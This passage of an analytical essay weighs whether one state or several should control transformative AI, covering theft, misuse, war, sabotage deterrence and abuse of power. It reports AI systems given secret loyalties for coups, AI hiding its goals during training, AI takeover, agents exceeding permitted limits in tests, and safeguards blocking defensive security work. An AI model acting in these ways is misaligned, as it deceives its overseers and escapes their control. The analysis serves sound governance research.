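Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and doesn't say whether the world should, on balance, build the system he describes. He acknowledges that the system could protect despots from rebellion, a danger he had already seen in a bad singleton. In the formula, this means that the system lowers *m* but also lowers T, the value of the future when a state with sole control governs badly.

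Surveillance might also raise *m*. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that totalitarianism creates some of the people who want to destroy everything, and that even well-meant surveillance could radicalise more people. He names the effect after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. A novel is weak evidence for how common such people are. If Bostrom is right that halving the apocalyptic residual would barely reduce the risk, doubling it should barely increase the risk.

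Ćirković's other proposal is to map possible technologies before anyone invents them, find the dangerous branches, and presumably avoid them. He thinks Bostrom's urn metaphor is too crude, because new technologies build on old ones in ways that experts can partly foresee. He offers the map as an addition to Bostrom's proposals. It could help whether one state controls AI or several share control, but rival states would have to agree on which branches to avoid, and anyone looking for a weapon could use the map.

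### Control and access

The number of states that control a model does not determine how many people can use it. Five governments could agree to keep a model inside guarded facilities, and a sole controller could sell access to everyone or publish the weights.

A single project might even have good reasons to share access to its AI widely. Forethought suggests that a single Western project could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell access, so that the project held less power over everyone else. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) likewise argues for keeping access to frontier AI open to many parties, within and across countries. Wider access could therefore help protect people from their rulers but also make misuse easier.

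The risk of misuse also depends on how people get access to a model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse and ban the users responsible. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic did this after discovering that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Nobody can do this for open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights and the developer can't take them back.

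But restrictions also hinder defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with closed models, but their safeguards misclassified the work as hacking and blocked it. The company used open-weight models instead.

### Stealing from five holders or from one

A hypothetical example shows how much the number of holders might affect the risk of theft. Suppose five states each have an independent 2 per cent chance of having a model stolen in any year. The chance of at least one theft that year is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for one equally secure holder. Over ten years, the chances rise to 64 per cent for the five states and 18 per cent for the single holder.

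The example assumes that attackers try no harder against a lone holder than they would against each of the five. Suppose the 2 per cent comes from 20 attempts a year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. If the attackers who would have targeted five holders all target one instead, it faces 100 attempts a year with no increase in their total effort, and its risk is about 9.5 per cent, the same as for the five together.

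A lone holder could respond by spending more on security. If this halved each attempt's chance of success, attackers would need ten times as many attempts to raise the risk from 2 to 9.6 per cent. Attackers might also get diminishing returns from extra effort. If doubling their effort multiplied their chance of success by only 1.5, the same increase in risk would take about 15 times the effort.

Merging Western projects would leave fewer security systems to defend and bring better government protection, though a big enough project could have more people and buildings to protect than the separate ones combined. Merging might also provoke earlier and more serious attacks, and Forethought could not settle which effect is larger. It thinks merging would probably do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which is highly capable and would have a stronger motive. That is somewhat encouraging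 for sole control, since terrorists are among the weaker thieves. But every excluded state would have a reason to steal the model, and one that succeeded might guard its copy badly.

Holders also differ in their risk of theft. If four states each have a 1 per cent risk and a fifth has a 20 per cent risk, the chance of at least one theft is 23 per cent, almost all of it due to the fifth. If the states relied on the same security software, the chance of at least one theft would be lower, just as a shared flaw lowers the chance of at least one alignment failure. A joint project with one well-guarded copy has a risk much closer to that of a single holder, although staff from several governments would have access to the copy.

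### How long a monopoly lasts

A monopoly can also end without theft if other developers catch up. *Open-weight models*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of about three months in October 2025. By May 2026, Epoch AI put the lag at four months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures are based on publicly available models, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

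The lag seems to be longer for hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers 70 short tasks and some longer simulated attacks, one of which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier, and on the long attacks it matched ones released almost seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't tune them for the tests.

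By October, Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places it six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's own index. The two organisations use different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

Restricted releases have given defenders some time. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months later, anyone could download Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which had strong abilities of the same kind. Fasano and colleagues wrote for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the timing they report roughly matches Barry's.

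OpenAI similarly limited GPT-6 Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). In November it offered GPT-6 Cyber only to selected customers. Tests that month by the evaluation company Vals suggest that such limits may do little to restrict access to strong cyber capabilities. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, another restricted OpenAI model met about 81 per cent of the objectives in simulated break-ins, and a DeepSeek model that anyone can download met 73 per cent. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's.

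If open developers catch up within six months, theft matters much less. In the invented example, the chance of a theft in that time is 1 per cent for one holder and 5 per cent for five, and after that the thieves could download an equally capable model anyway. But all these lags come from a world where rivals can train and publish models, and a state with sole control might forbid both. The lags suggest that it would have only a few months to start enforcing the ban, and less time if AI began to speed up its own development.

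### Evidence from a laboratory

The cyber evidence does not show whether AI would help someone make a biological weapon. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus. About half could use AI models and the internet, and the rest only the internet. Around 5 per cent of the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with nearly 7 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

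Because so few people in either group finished, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and the AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. The trial used models from mid-2025, and no comparable trial has used the much stronger models of 2026. A trial with novices also can't show how much AI would help a trained biologist.

### What this implies for *m*

A stolen model leads to catastrophe only if someone uses it for mass harm and defences fail. A rough *m* for each arrangement is its ten-year chance of theft multiplied by the chance that a theft leads to catastrophe. The last column shows the survival ratio R if the other risks are equal.

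| Chance that a theft leads to catastrophe | *m*, one holder | *m*, five holders | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9% | 3.2% | 0.98 |
| 20% | 3.7% | 12.7% | 0.91 |
| 50% | 9.1% | 31.8% | 0.75 |

Even a large difference in security barely affects R if most thefts are survivable. Nobody has a good basis for choosing a row. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 can build working attacks on the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, but such attacks fall far short of ending civilisation. An engineered pandemic might come close to it, and the only laboratory trial is too small and too old to rule out substantial help from AI.

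It is also uncertain whether sole or shared control has the lower *m*. Sole control probably does if the state restricts access and can stop others from building their own models. That advantage could disappear if attackers concentrate on the single holder, and *m* is higher under sole control if that state publishes its weights while five rivals would have guarded theirs.

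## War before and after one state gains control

A state with sole control of transformative AI would have no rivals able to fight it. Some rivals might foresee this and go to war while they still have a chance. Wars that start before a state gains control are part of the risk of trying to gain it. The probability of catastrophic war, *w*, includes only wars that start once the arrangement has settled.

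### Why a losing state might attack

War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments that agree about who would probably win should prefer a settlement that reflects those odds. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational governments sometimes fight anyway. One of his answers is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has an incentive to bluff. Another is the commitment problem. Both sides may prefer a settlement to war, but if one of them will soon be strong enough to profit from breaking it, the other has no reason to trust it.

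In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell argued that states fight when power is about to shift so far and so fast that the rising state can't offer the declining state enough to make up for what it will lose.

An invented case shows how this might work with AI. The benefits of transformative AI total 100 units, and one state is about to gain sole control. Its rival expects to get 10 units if it doesn't attack. If it attacks now, it has a 40 per cent chance of taking all 100, but it loses 20 in the war whoever wins. Its expected gain from attacking is therefore 0.4 × 100 − 20 = 20, so it will attack unless the other state promises it more than 20 and it trusts that promise.

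If the war would also cost the leader 20, the leader can expect 0.6 × 100 − 20 = 40 from fighting. Both would do better with a peaceful split that gave 70 to the leader and 30 to the rival. The leader might promise this, but once it is dominant, nobody can make it hand over more than 10. It could pay some of the money in advance. But if only 5 of the 100 exists before the leader becomes dominant, the rival still gets at most 15, so it attacks. This is a particular problem with AI because most of the benefits would probably arrive after the shift in power.

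The rival would accept its 10 if its chance of winning were below 30 per cent, or if its losses from the war were above 30. Its chance of winning falls as the leader pulls ahead, so it has a reason to attack early. A war that looks worthwhile to the rival could still be terrible for humanity, because people in other countries might die in the war or in a famine after it.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, considers whether the leader could make its promise believable. He finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could do before gaining dominance that would bind it afterwards. One possibility is to train American AI never to help overthrow a foreign government, and to block any attempt to build a successor without that rule. The United States might not want to restrict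 itself so tightly, and China would need some way to check that it had. In the invented case, though, the safeguard would only have to raise what the rival expects from 10 to a little over 20.

### Three dangers of a race

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that a country racing to superintelligence might be overtaken, provoke a war, or lose control of the AI, partly because racing developers take fewer precautions.

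Being overtaken in AI is bad for the country that loses, but if everyone's welfare counts equally, it is bad for humanity only if the winner is less likely to govern well than the loser would have been. War and loss of control over AI would harm people everywhere.

A race to build transformative AI could make war more likely even if nobody planned one. Armed forces would automate faster, which would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a state that was falling behind might hand nuclear launch decisions to AI. The balance of power would also be harder to judge, because governments can count missiles but have no reliable way to measure a rival's AI. Both sides might believe they would win, and one might not know that the other had already hacked its systems.

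Rendall and his co-authors are less sure that a state would deliberately start a war to stop a rival's AI programme. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not destroy the programme. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so either would be taking a huge risk to stop something that looked harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might do so again if it saw that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. In addition, a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, where China and the United States could already end up at war.

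A chapter by Karl Mueller in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) suggests another reason China might not attack. China could let the United States develop AGI first, steal the results, and try to make better use of them, in which case sabotage would be counterproductive. Mueller adds that what leaders believe about the race matters more than how fast AI is actually advancing.

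This supports a main worry in the triple-risk paper. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is racing to superintelligence, and they fear that American talk of a race could start one. The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, by contrast, argued in 2024 that the United States should build a healthy lead and use it to set up an international safety regime. Rendall and colleagues reply that he seems to assume China would allow this without starting a preventive war. The commitment problem makes that a large assumption, since China would have to trust the terms it would get afterwards.

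### Deterrence by sabotage

The threat of attack might also prevent war if it deters every state from seeking dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Any state that seeks dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage its AI project, so no state tries. The sabotage could escalate from covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run to missile strikes on datacentres.

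Hendrycks and his co-authors think the leading AI powers are already in this position, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. To keep the arrangement stable, they recommend that states make clear how they would escalate, build datacentres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside.

"Superintelligence Strategy" opposes an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence because China could watch the site by satellite and would not wait for the United States to dictate terms. As a precedent, it cites the early 1960s, when the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. The United States never attacked, so the example also shows that a government can consider such an attack and decide against it.

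Delaney breaks the argument into three claims, with the United States as the leader, and gives his rough confidence in each:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence (70 per cent).
- If so, China will carry out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months (60 per cent).
- If it does, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent).

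Multiplying the three gives about 25 per cent. His figures also imply probabilities for the other ways things could go:

| Outcome | Implied probability |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 30% |
| China expects to, but does not cause a six-month delay | 28% |
| China causes the delay and the United States does not back down | 17% |
| China causes the delay and the United States backs down | 25% |

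The 17 per cent is the most worrying figure for *humanity*, although it isn't the probability of a nuclear war, because the United States might move its datacentres underground and carry on. If one in ten of these confrontations ended in a war from which humanity never recovered, the risk from this source would be 1.7 per cent.

One objection to deterrence by sabotage is that it has no clear red line. Everybody can recognise a nuclear attack, but a state can add computing power a little at a time and never give its rivals an obvious moment to act. Delaney answers that vague threats can work too. Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its jets would have to do before NATO shot it down, but it is still more careful than it would be if NATO never responded.

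*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that deterrence also requires each side to see enough of the other's AI programme and to be able to damage it. The precedents are the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and more recent cyberattacks on those of Iran and North Korea. These are only partly encouraging, because Germany and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and North Korea built its weapons anyway.

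Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this kind of deterrence could prevent a race, but they worry that if states learn to block cyberattacks and covert sabotage, missiles will be the only threat left and every dispute about AI will carry a risk of open war. Delaney notes that anyone who wants the arrangement to last should therefore prefer that AI companies not adopt the strictest cybersecurity. Weaker security would make it easier to sabotage AI projects without missiles, but it would also make theft easier and so increase the risk of misuse.

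### Whether AI would cancel nuclear deterrence

In another chapter of the Perry World House collection, Fearon doubts that AI would let any state conquer a nuclear-armed one. Nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, so even a weak nuclear state is very dangerous to invade. North Korea has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but it can deter an invasion without a powerful ally.

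AI could change this only by making possible either a first strike that left the victim unable to retaliate or a nearly perfect defence. The first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at about the same time, and nobody could test it realistically beforehand. If the attack depends on 1,000 independent steps, and each works 99.9 per cent of the time, the whole attack succeeds only 37 per cent of the time. The defender can also make the attack harder by using decoys or moving submarines into large lakes.

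A perfect defence looks no easier to build. A shield that stopped every missile would not stop a bomb already smuggled into a city. States can also protect their nuclear systems from hacking by disconnecting them from outside networks.

Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons. He is wary of arguments that allow superintelligence to do anything the laws of physics permit, because no policy could protect against every imaginable threat. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, which is true but doesn't show that this threat is likely.

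They argue more convincingly that false fears can also start wars. A government that wrongly thinks it is about to lose its deterrent might fire first in a crisis. Fearon himself considers this more likely than a planned first strike. He also expects states to build new weapons to protect their deterrents, which would create further risks.

If he is right about the weapons, the rival in the invented case has less reason to attack. It would lose far more than 30 in a nuclear war, and it could expect to keep more than 10 because it could still defend its vital interests. But the leader would not have sole control. It might be much richer and stronger than everyone else and still be unable to impose its will on other nuclear states.

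Nine states have nuclear weapons, so a leading state that was already one of them would need to neutralise the other eight. If it had an independent 90 per cent chance of success against each, it would have a 43 per cent chance of neutralising all eight. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a lesser advantage, "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can subdue its adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence. More than half of humanity lives in countries without their own nuclear weapons, and some of those people might notice little difference between subnuclear dominance and sole control.

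### Whether a dominant power keeps the peace

Scholars of international relations have long argued about a milder version of control by one state, in which one state is much stronger than any other but can't do whatever it likes.

Robert Gilpin argued in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) that a dominant state sets up an order that others largely accept, and that great wars come when a challenger outgrows it. His evidence runs from the war between Athens and Sparta to the two world wars. William Wohlforth applied similar reasoning to the United States in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999). He compared its economic output and military spending with those of its rivals, and its lead with that of earlier leading states such as nineteenth-century Britain. He concluded that the size of the American lead gave other major powers little reason to compete for first place, which removed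 one of the main causes of war between great powers.

Nuno Monteiro disagreed in *Unrest Assured* (2011). He pointed out that the United States was at war in 13 of the first 22 years after the Cold War. Those 22 years made up less than 10 per cent of its history but included more than 25 per cent of its total time at war. He argued that a dominant power has nobody to restrain it, and that a small state it threatens can't turn to another great power for protection, so the small state may arm itself or fight.

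Both sides can be right because they mostly discuss different wars. Monteiro counts 1999, when NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days, as one year of war, the same as any year of the Second World War. Gilpin and Wohlforth are mainly concerned with wars between great powers, the only wars with much chance of being severe enough to count in *w*.

The evidence for the American period is also thin because it covers only one dominant country for a couple of decades. The wars might be due to American policy rather than to dominance itself, and the peace between great powers might be due to nuclear weapons, which they had before the Cold War ended.

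The United States never had anything like sole control. Russia and China kept their nuclear deterrents, and the Taliban outlasted the American army in Afghanistan. A state whose AI could find and disarm every opponent would face few wars of the kind Monteiro counts, because nobody could fight back for long. It could also stop other countries from building transformative AI, so Gilpin's rising challenger might never appear.

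This makes a low *w* under sole control plausible, but the absence of war wouldn't mean that people were safe. A state could crush a foreign population without a battle, which the formula counts as abuse rather than war. Civil war is still possible, because factions inside the state might fight over who commands the AI.

### When a balance of powers collapses

A balance of powers lasts only if the leading state can't eliminate the others before they are able to defend themselves. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, who compared one superintelligence with many, have a simple model of this race between attack and defence. In their Lag-Attack-Defence model, one AI agent reaches a dangerous level of capability first and another follows. The leader wins if

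attack time < lag + defence time

Attack time is how long the leader needs to prepare and carry out its attack. The lag is how far behind the follower is, and defence time is how long the follower then needs to protect itself.

Suppose an attack takes 60 days, the follower is 30 days behind, and a defence takes 40 days. The follower would be safe on day 70, but the attack comes on day 60, so the leader wins. If the follower were only 15 days behind, it would be safe on day 55 and the balance would survive. The leader always wins if the lag alone is longer than the attack time, however good the follower's defences would have been. Sabotage can help preserve a balance by slowing the leader and so reducing the lag.

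Nobody would know these times exactly. If each is the mean of an independent normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 20 days for the attack and 10 days for each of the others, the leader has about a 66 per cent chance of winning with a 30-day lag and a 42 per cent chance with a 15-day lag.

The more rivals a leader has, the harder it is to attack them successfully. If the leader had an independent 66 per cent chance of beating each of four followers, it would have only a 19 per cent chance of beating all four. It would also have to divide its resources between four attacks. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect a leader to attack unless failure would seriously harm it, and to be more cautious if it isn't sure it is ahead.

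The model was built for AI agents and fits states less well. It assumes that a successful attack permanently disables the victim and that a completed defence works forever, but states have to keep renewing their defences as weapons improve. It also leaves out bargaining, although states can make deals.

Some states also have a nuclear deterrent before the contest begins. If it still works, the leader gains nothing from attacking first. If AI makes it possible to get around the deterrent, the victim has to develop a countermeasure, and the lag matters again. Even if the balance survives one such breakthrough, a later one could end it.

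### One large risk or a small risk every year

War can break out even if the balance of power between states never collapses. In his chapter for Perry World House, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage describes a "flash war", in which automated weapons on both sides react to each other so fast that the conflict escalates out of control before any human understands it. The name comes from the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. Several states with powerful military AI would face this danger as long as they remained armed against each other.

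Rendall and colleagues consider it nearly certain that nuclear deterrence will fail in the long run. Suppose a balance of powers carries a 0.2 per cent annual risk of a war from which humanity never recovers, which adds up to 18 per cent over a century. If settled sole control carries no such risk and all other risks are equal, the survival ratio R is 0.82.

Suppose that an attempt to gain sole control has a 15 per cent chance of causing a war of this kind, and that the danger ends if the attempt succeeds. The accumulated risk of war under a balance of powers is then lower for the first 81 years and higher after that.

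The result depends heavily on whether the annual risk stays the same. If treaties and better safeguards halved it every twenty years, the total risk would stay below about 6 per cent however long the balance lasted. R would then be about 0.94, and the 15 per cent gamble would never reduce expected deaths from war.

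## Abuse by a state that no one can check

A state with sole control might end great-power war permanently and still treat most people badly, since nobody could stop it. To estimate *b*, the probability that the state acts benevolently, or T, the value of the future if it doesn't, we need to know what would restrain a government that had no rivals and needed little help from its own people.

### What restrains rulers now

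Rulers depend on soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse to obey. In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers carried out their orders slowly and reluctantly, and 190 legislators got into the chamber and voted to end martial law. The president gave in within hours. If AI systems trained to obey him had guarded the doors, the vote might not have taken place.

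Rulers also depend on workers and taxpayers. A government that starves or imprisons its workforce loses revenue, so even a selfish one has some reason to keep people healthy and educated. If AI and robots produced nearly everything, that reason would disappear and a general strike would achieve nothing. Governments that live on oil revenue already depend less on their taxpayers, and many of them rule harshly. Norway is an exception, but it was already a stable democracy when it found oil.

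Other states can restrain a state that abuses its people by sheltering exiles, imposing sanctions and taking in people who want to leave. Around three million people left East Germany before it built the Berlin Wall in 1961. Sole control removes this restraint by definition.

These restraints may not all disappear at once. A state might gain sole control of transformative AI while it still relied on human soldiers and workers at home. Its citizens would then keep some influence over it for a while, but people abroad might have none from the start.

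Great power may also make people worse. Most of us need help from people about as powerful as we are and have to consider their anger, which restrains many of our selfish impulses. A ruler who needs nobody lacks that restraint and probably hears honest criticism less often. The position would also attract people who want power for its own sake, even if the government that created it meant well.

### How one state could become a few people

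*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group could use AI to seize a government, including a democratic one. A head of state could replace human soldiers and officials with AI loyal to him personally. Someone who helps build AI systems could give them a secret loyalty, which those systems might pass on to later ones they help develop. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it for strategy, hacking and weapons design until they could overpower everyone else.

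All of these methods reduce the number of people who have to cooperate. If each conspirator has a 1 per cent chance of exposing the plot, a plot that needs 500 officers has less than a 1 per cent chance of staying secret, while one that needs five people has a 95 per cent chance. If such a coup succeeded, only a handful of people in the world might hold power, although one state would still officially be in control.

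States that share control are vulnerable to coups too, but a single successful coup would not give the plotters the whole world, as it would under sole control. If each of five states had an independent 20 per cent chance of falling to a small group, there would be a 67 per cent chance that at least one fell and a 0.03 per cent chance that all five did. These two figures would be closer together if plotters in one country copied those in another. The remaining governments could limit what the new regime did abroad, though they might do little for the people living under it.

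An attempted coup might also cause an alignment failure. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of the report *AI-enabled coups* points out that the plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them and could not easily have people control it at the same time. That would make it much easier for a misaligned system to take power for itself.

### Citizens and foreigners

Even if the state with sole control is a democracy and remains one, its elections, courts and newspapers would mainly protect its own citizens. The United States has about 343 million people, or 4 per cent of humanity. If these institutions restrained the American government perfectly, the other 96 per cent would still have to rely on American goodwill.

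Voters care somewhat about foreigners, and some have relatives abroad, but few rich countries have ever given the 0.7 per cent of national income in aid that the United Nations has long asked of them. The probability that a government treats its own citizens well is therefore a poor guide to *b*, which requires governing for everyone.

### Accountability and growth

It is hard to tell whether accountable government makes people better off, because democracies and dictatorships differ in many other ways. Countries also tend to become democracies just after an economic slump, which can make democracy look worse for growth than it is.

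Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019) tried to deal with both problems in *Democracy Does Cause Growth*. They used data on 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, a period with 122 transitions to democracy and 71 reversals. Their main method compares countries that changed with those that did not, allowing for each country's lasting characteristics and recent economic performance. It shows that becoming a democracy raised GDP per person by about 20 per cent over 25 years. A second method, which makes fewer assumptions about how the effect develops over time, gives 20 to 25 per cent.

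Neither method rules out some hidden change that makes a country both richer and more democratic. Acemoglu and his co-authors therefore also used the fact that democracy spreads in regional waves. A country is more likely to democratise when others nearby do, whatever its own economic prospects. The growth that follows these waves implies a gain of about 25 per cent. Democracies also seemed to invest more, enact more economic reforms, provide better schooling and health care, and have less unrest, though the evidence on these channels is weaker.

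The effect may be smaller than this. Eberhardt's *Democracy, Growth, Heterogeneity, and Robustness* (2022) reanalysed the same data but let the effect of democracy differ from country to country. It found an average gain of about 10 per cent, with fairly large differences between countries. The result based on regional waves stopped being statistically significant when Eberhardt dropped between 3 and 7 per cent of the observations, whereas his own estimate stayed significant until he had dropped at least a third.

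A gain of 10 or 20 per cent is tiny compared with the difference between a good and a terrible world government. But the dictatorships in these data were restrained by having neighbours and needing workers, so the figures may greatly understate the benefit of accountability if those restraints were gone. The figures also measure only the income of a country's own people, so they don't show whether democracies treat foreigners better.

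### Famine and mass killing

The economist Amartya Sen wrote in *Insurance Against Famine* (1998) that no substantial famine had ever occurred in a democracy with a relatively free press. In *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999), he argued that governments can easily prevent famines if they try, and that elections and newspapers force them to make the effort.

His critics have found cases that don't fit. *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (Myhrvold-Hanssen, 2003) points to Bihar in 1966–67, when India was already a democracy. *The Malawi 2002 Famine* (Rubin, 2008) finds that Malawi had a famine despite a free press and a government that paid close attention to food supplies. It attributes the famine to worsening relations with foreign donors when the weak government particularly depended on them.

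Malawi's government lacked the means to prevent famine, but a state with transformative AI would have them in abundance. Whether it prevented a famine would depend almost entirely on whether it wanted to, which accountability affects. But Sen also lists colonies among the places where famines occurred. The Bengal famine of 1943 killed as many as three million people under British rule. Britain was a democracy, but Bengalis had no vote in its elections. If a democracy had sole control of transformative AI, most of the world's people would be in much the same position.

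In *Death by Government* (1994), the political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated that governments murdered about 170 million people between 1900 and 1987, and that democracies were responsible for only about 2 million of those deaths. Many scholars think his totals are too high, but the difference between democracies and other governments is so large that it would remain even if his estimates were far off. Most of the deaths he attributed to democracies were of foreigners, such as civilians bombed in wartime.

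Barbara Harff's *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (2003) compared 126 civil wars and regime collapses that started between 1955 and 1997, 35 of which led to genocide or political mass murder. A model with six risk factors correctly identified whether mass killing followed in 74 per cent of cases. The factors included autocratic rule and having little trade with other countries. The link with trade suggests that governments restrain themselves partly because they depend on outsiders. A state with sole control of transformative AI would have no outsiders it needed to please.

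### Where democracies are heading

The states that might gain sole control can become more or less democratic over time. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the V-Dem Institute's annual survey, counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. About 74 per cent of people live in autocracies, up from 50 per cent in 2005. Only 7 per cent live in liberal democracies, where courts and legislatures check the government effectively. The report finds that 44 countries are becoming more autocratic, up from 12 in 2005, and 18 are becoming more democratic.

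China is among the lowest-scoring countries. The United States has lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in more than 50 years, according to Nord and colleagues.

The score for legislative constraints on the president fell by a third in 2025, to its lowest level in over a century, while the score for elections stayed stable. These scores are judgements by country experts, so others may dispute the size of the fall. But the legislature is one of the bodies that would have to stop a president from misusing transformative AI, and its power can shrink quickly even without AI.

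### Human takeover and AI takeover

Someone who seizes power is unlikely to be a typical politician. In a rough research note, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) asks whether such a person would rule worse than a misaligned AI. The formula scores an alignment failure at 0, so if abuse could be that bad or worse, T is 0 or negative. In that case, a state that prevented an alignment failure but ruled the world cruelly would have achieved little.

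Davidson expects the average AI to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would. Evolution and everyday life often reward people for being selfish, while developers train AI to be honest and kind, and can monitor its behaviour and even its thinking. But the relevant comparison is between the people and AI systems that would actually take over, and both are probably worse than average.

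An invented example shows how much this selection can matter. Suppose people's values follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, where higher is better. AI systems' values have a mean of 1 but a standard deviation of 3, because they are much harder to predict. If only those below −1 seize power, the AI systems that do so average about −2.8 and the humans about −1.5, even though AI systems have better values on average.

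Davidson doubts that selection works quite like this for AI. He thinks that whether an AI seizes power depends mainly on whether it accepts human control, so a takeover would be only moderate evidence that its other values were bad. He expects strong selection among humans, because people willing to seize the world are more likely to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous. Some people are also vengeful or sadistic, and an AI with merely strange goals is less likely to be. Overall, he leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

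Several commenters in the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* object that its argument holds only if alignment is easy. A capable AI that wanted power would behave well during training whatever its goals, so its good behaviour would reveal little about them. Davidson himself worries that developers will increasingly train AI on automated tasks that reward success rather than kindness. That worry looks more serious since 2026, when AI agents acted outside their permitted limits during tests.

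Another objection is that AI is more likely than a human ruler to cause human extinction. Few people want humanity to die out, and even tyrants usually want other people around to admire or fear them. As long as people survive, their situation might improve. One commenter replies that past conquerors spared people partly because they needed them, and that a ruler who could replace people with AI might not spare them. No ruler has ever had that option, so we can't settle the question from history.

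I find the selection effect more persuasive for a coup leader than for a state that gains sole control through ordinary research.

The selection effect can still apply to governments. Suppose half of the governments that could gain sole control would govern for everyone's benefit. If 10 per cent of the benevolent ones tried to dominate the world, compared with 40 per cent of the others, only a fifth of the governments that tried would be benevolent. But if benevolent governments raced for control because they feared a worse rival, both kinds might try about equally often, and the selection effect would mostly disappear.

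### Whether abundance would make rulers kinder

Many cruel people are cruel because they gain from it. Davidson suggests that someone who already runs the world, and has more than he could ever use, has less reason to mistreat anyone and might behave better once he is secure.

Generosity would become cheaper as output grew. If it took half of today's world output to give everyone outside the ruling group a decent life, it would take only 0.5 per cent of an output a hundred times larger. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that AI could bring enough abundance to give everyone a lifestyle that today's billionaires would envy. A ruler with even a slight concern for other people might be willing to pay for that.

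One LessWrong commenter doubts this, because people's wants grow with their wealth. People in rich countries have far more than they need to survive, but most still want more and give little to strangers. Rich countries have typically given about 0.3 per cent of national income in aid. If the American economy were a hundred times its present size, 0.3 per cent of it would provide about $1,100 a year for each foreigner, roughly the World Bank's threshold for extreme poverty. Giving at the present rate would therefore end the worst poverty but leave most of humanity extremely poor by the standards of the time.

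Abundance also does not weaken motives unrelated to wealth. A ruler can want revenge, obedience or religious conformity just as much when he is rich, and AI would make them easier to achieve.

### Whether rules could bind a government

A government would find it harder to break the law if the AI that did its work refused to help. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers train AI to refuse to assist coups, whoever gives the order, and that auditors check systems for secret loyalties. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models prohibits them from helping anyone, including Anthropic, to concentrate power illegitimately. AI like this might be a better safeguard than human soldiers, who can be bribed or coerced by threats to their families.

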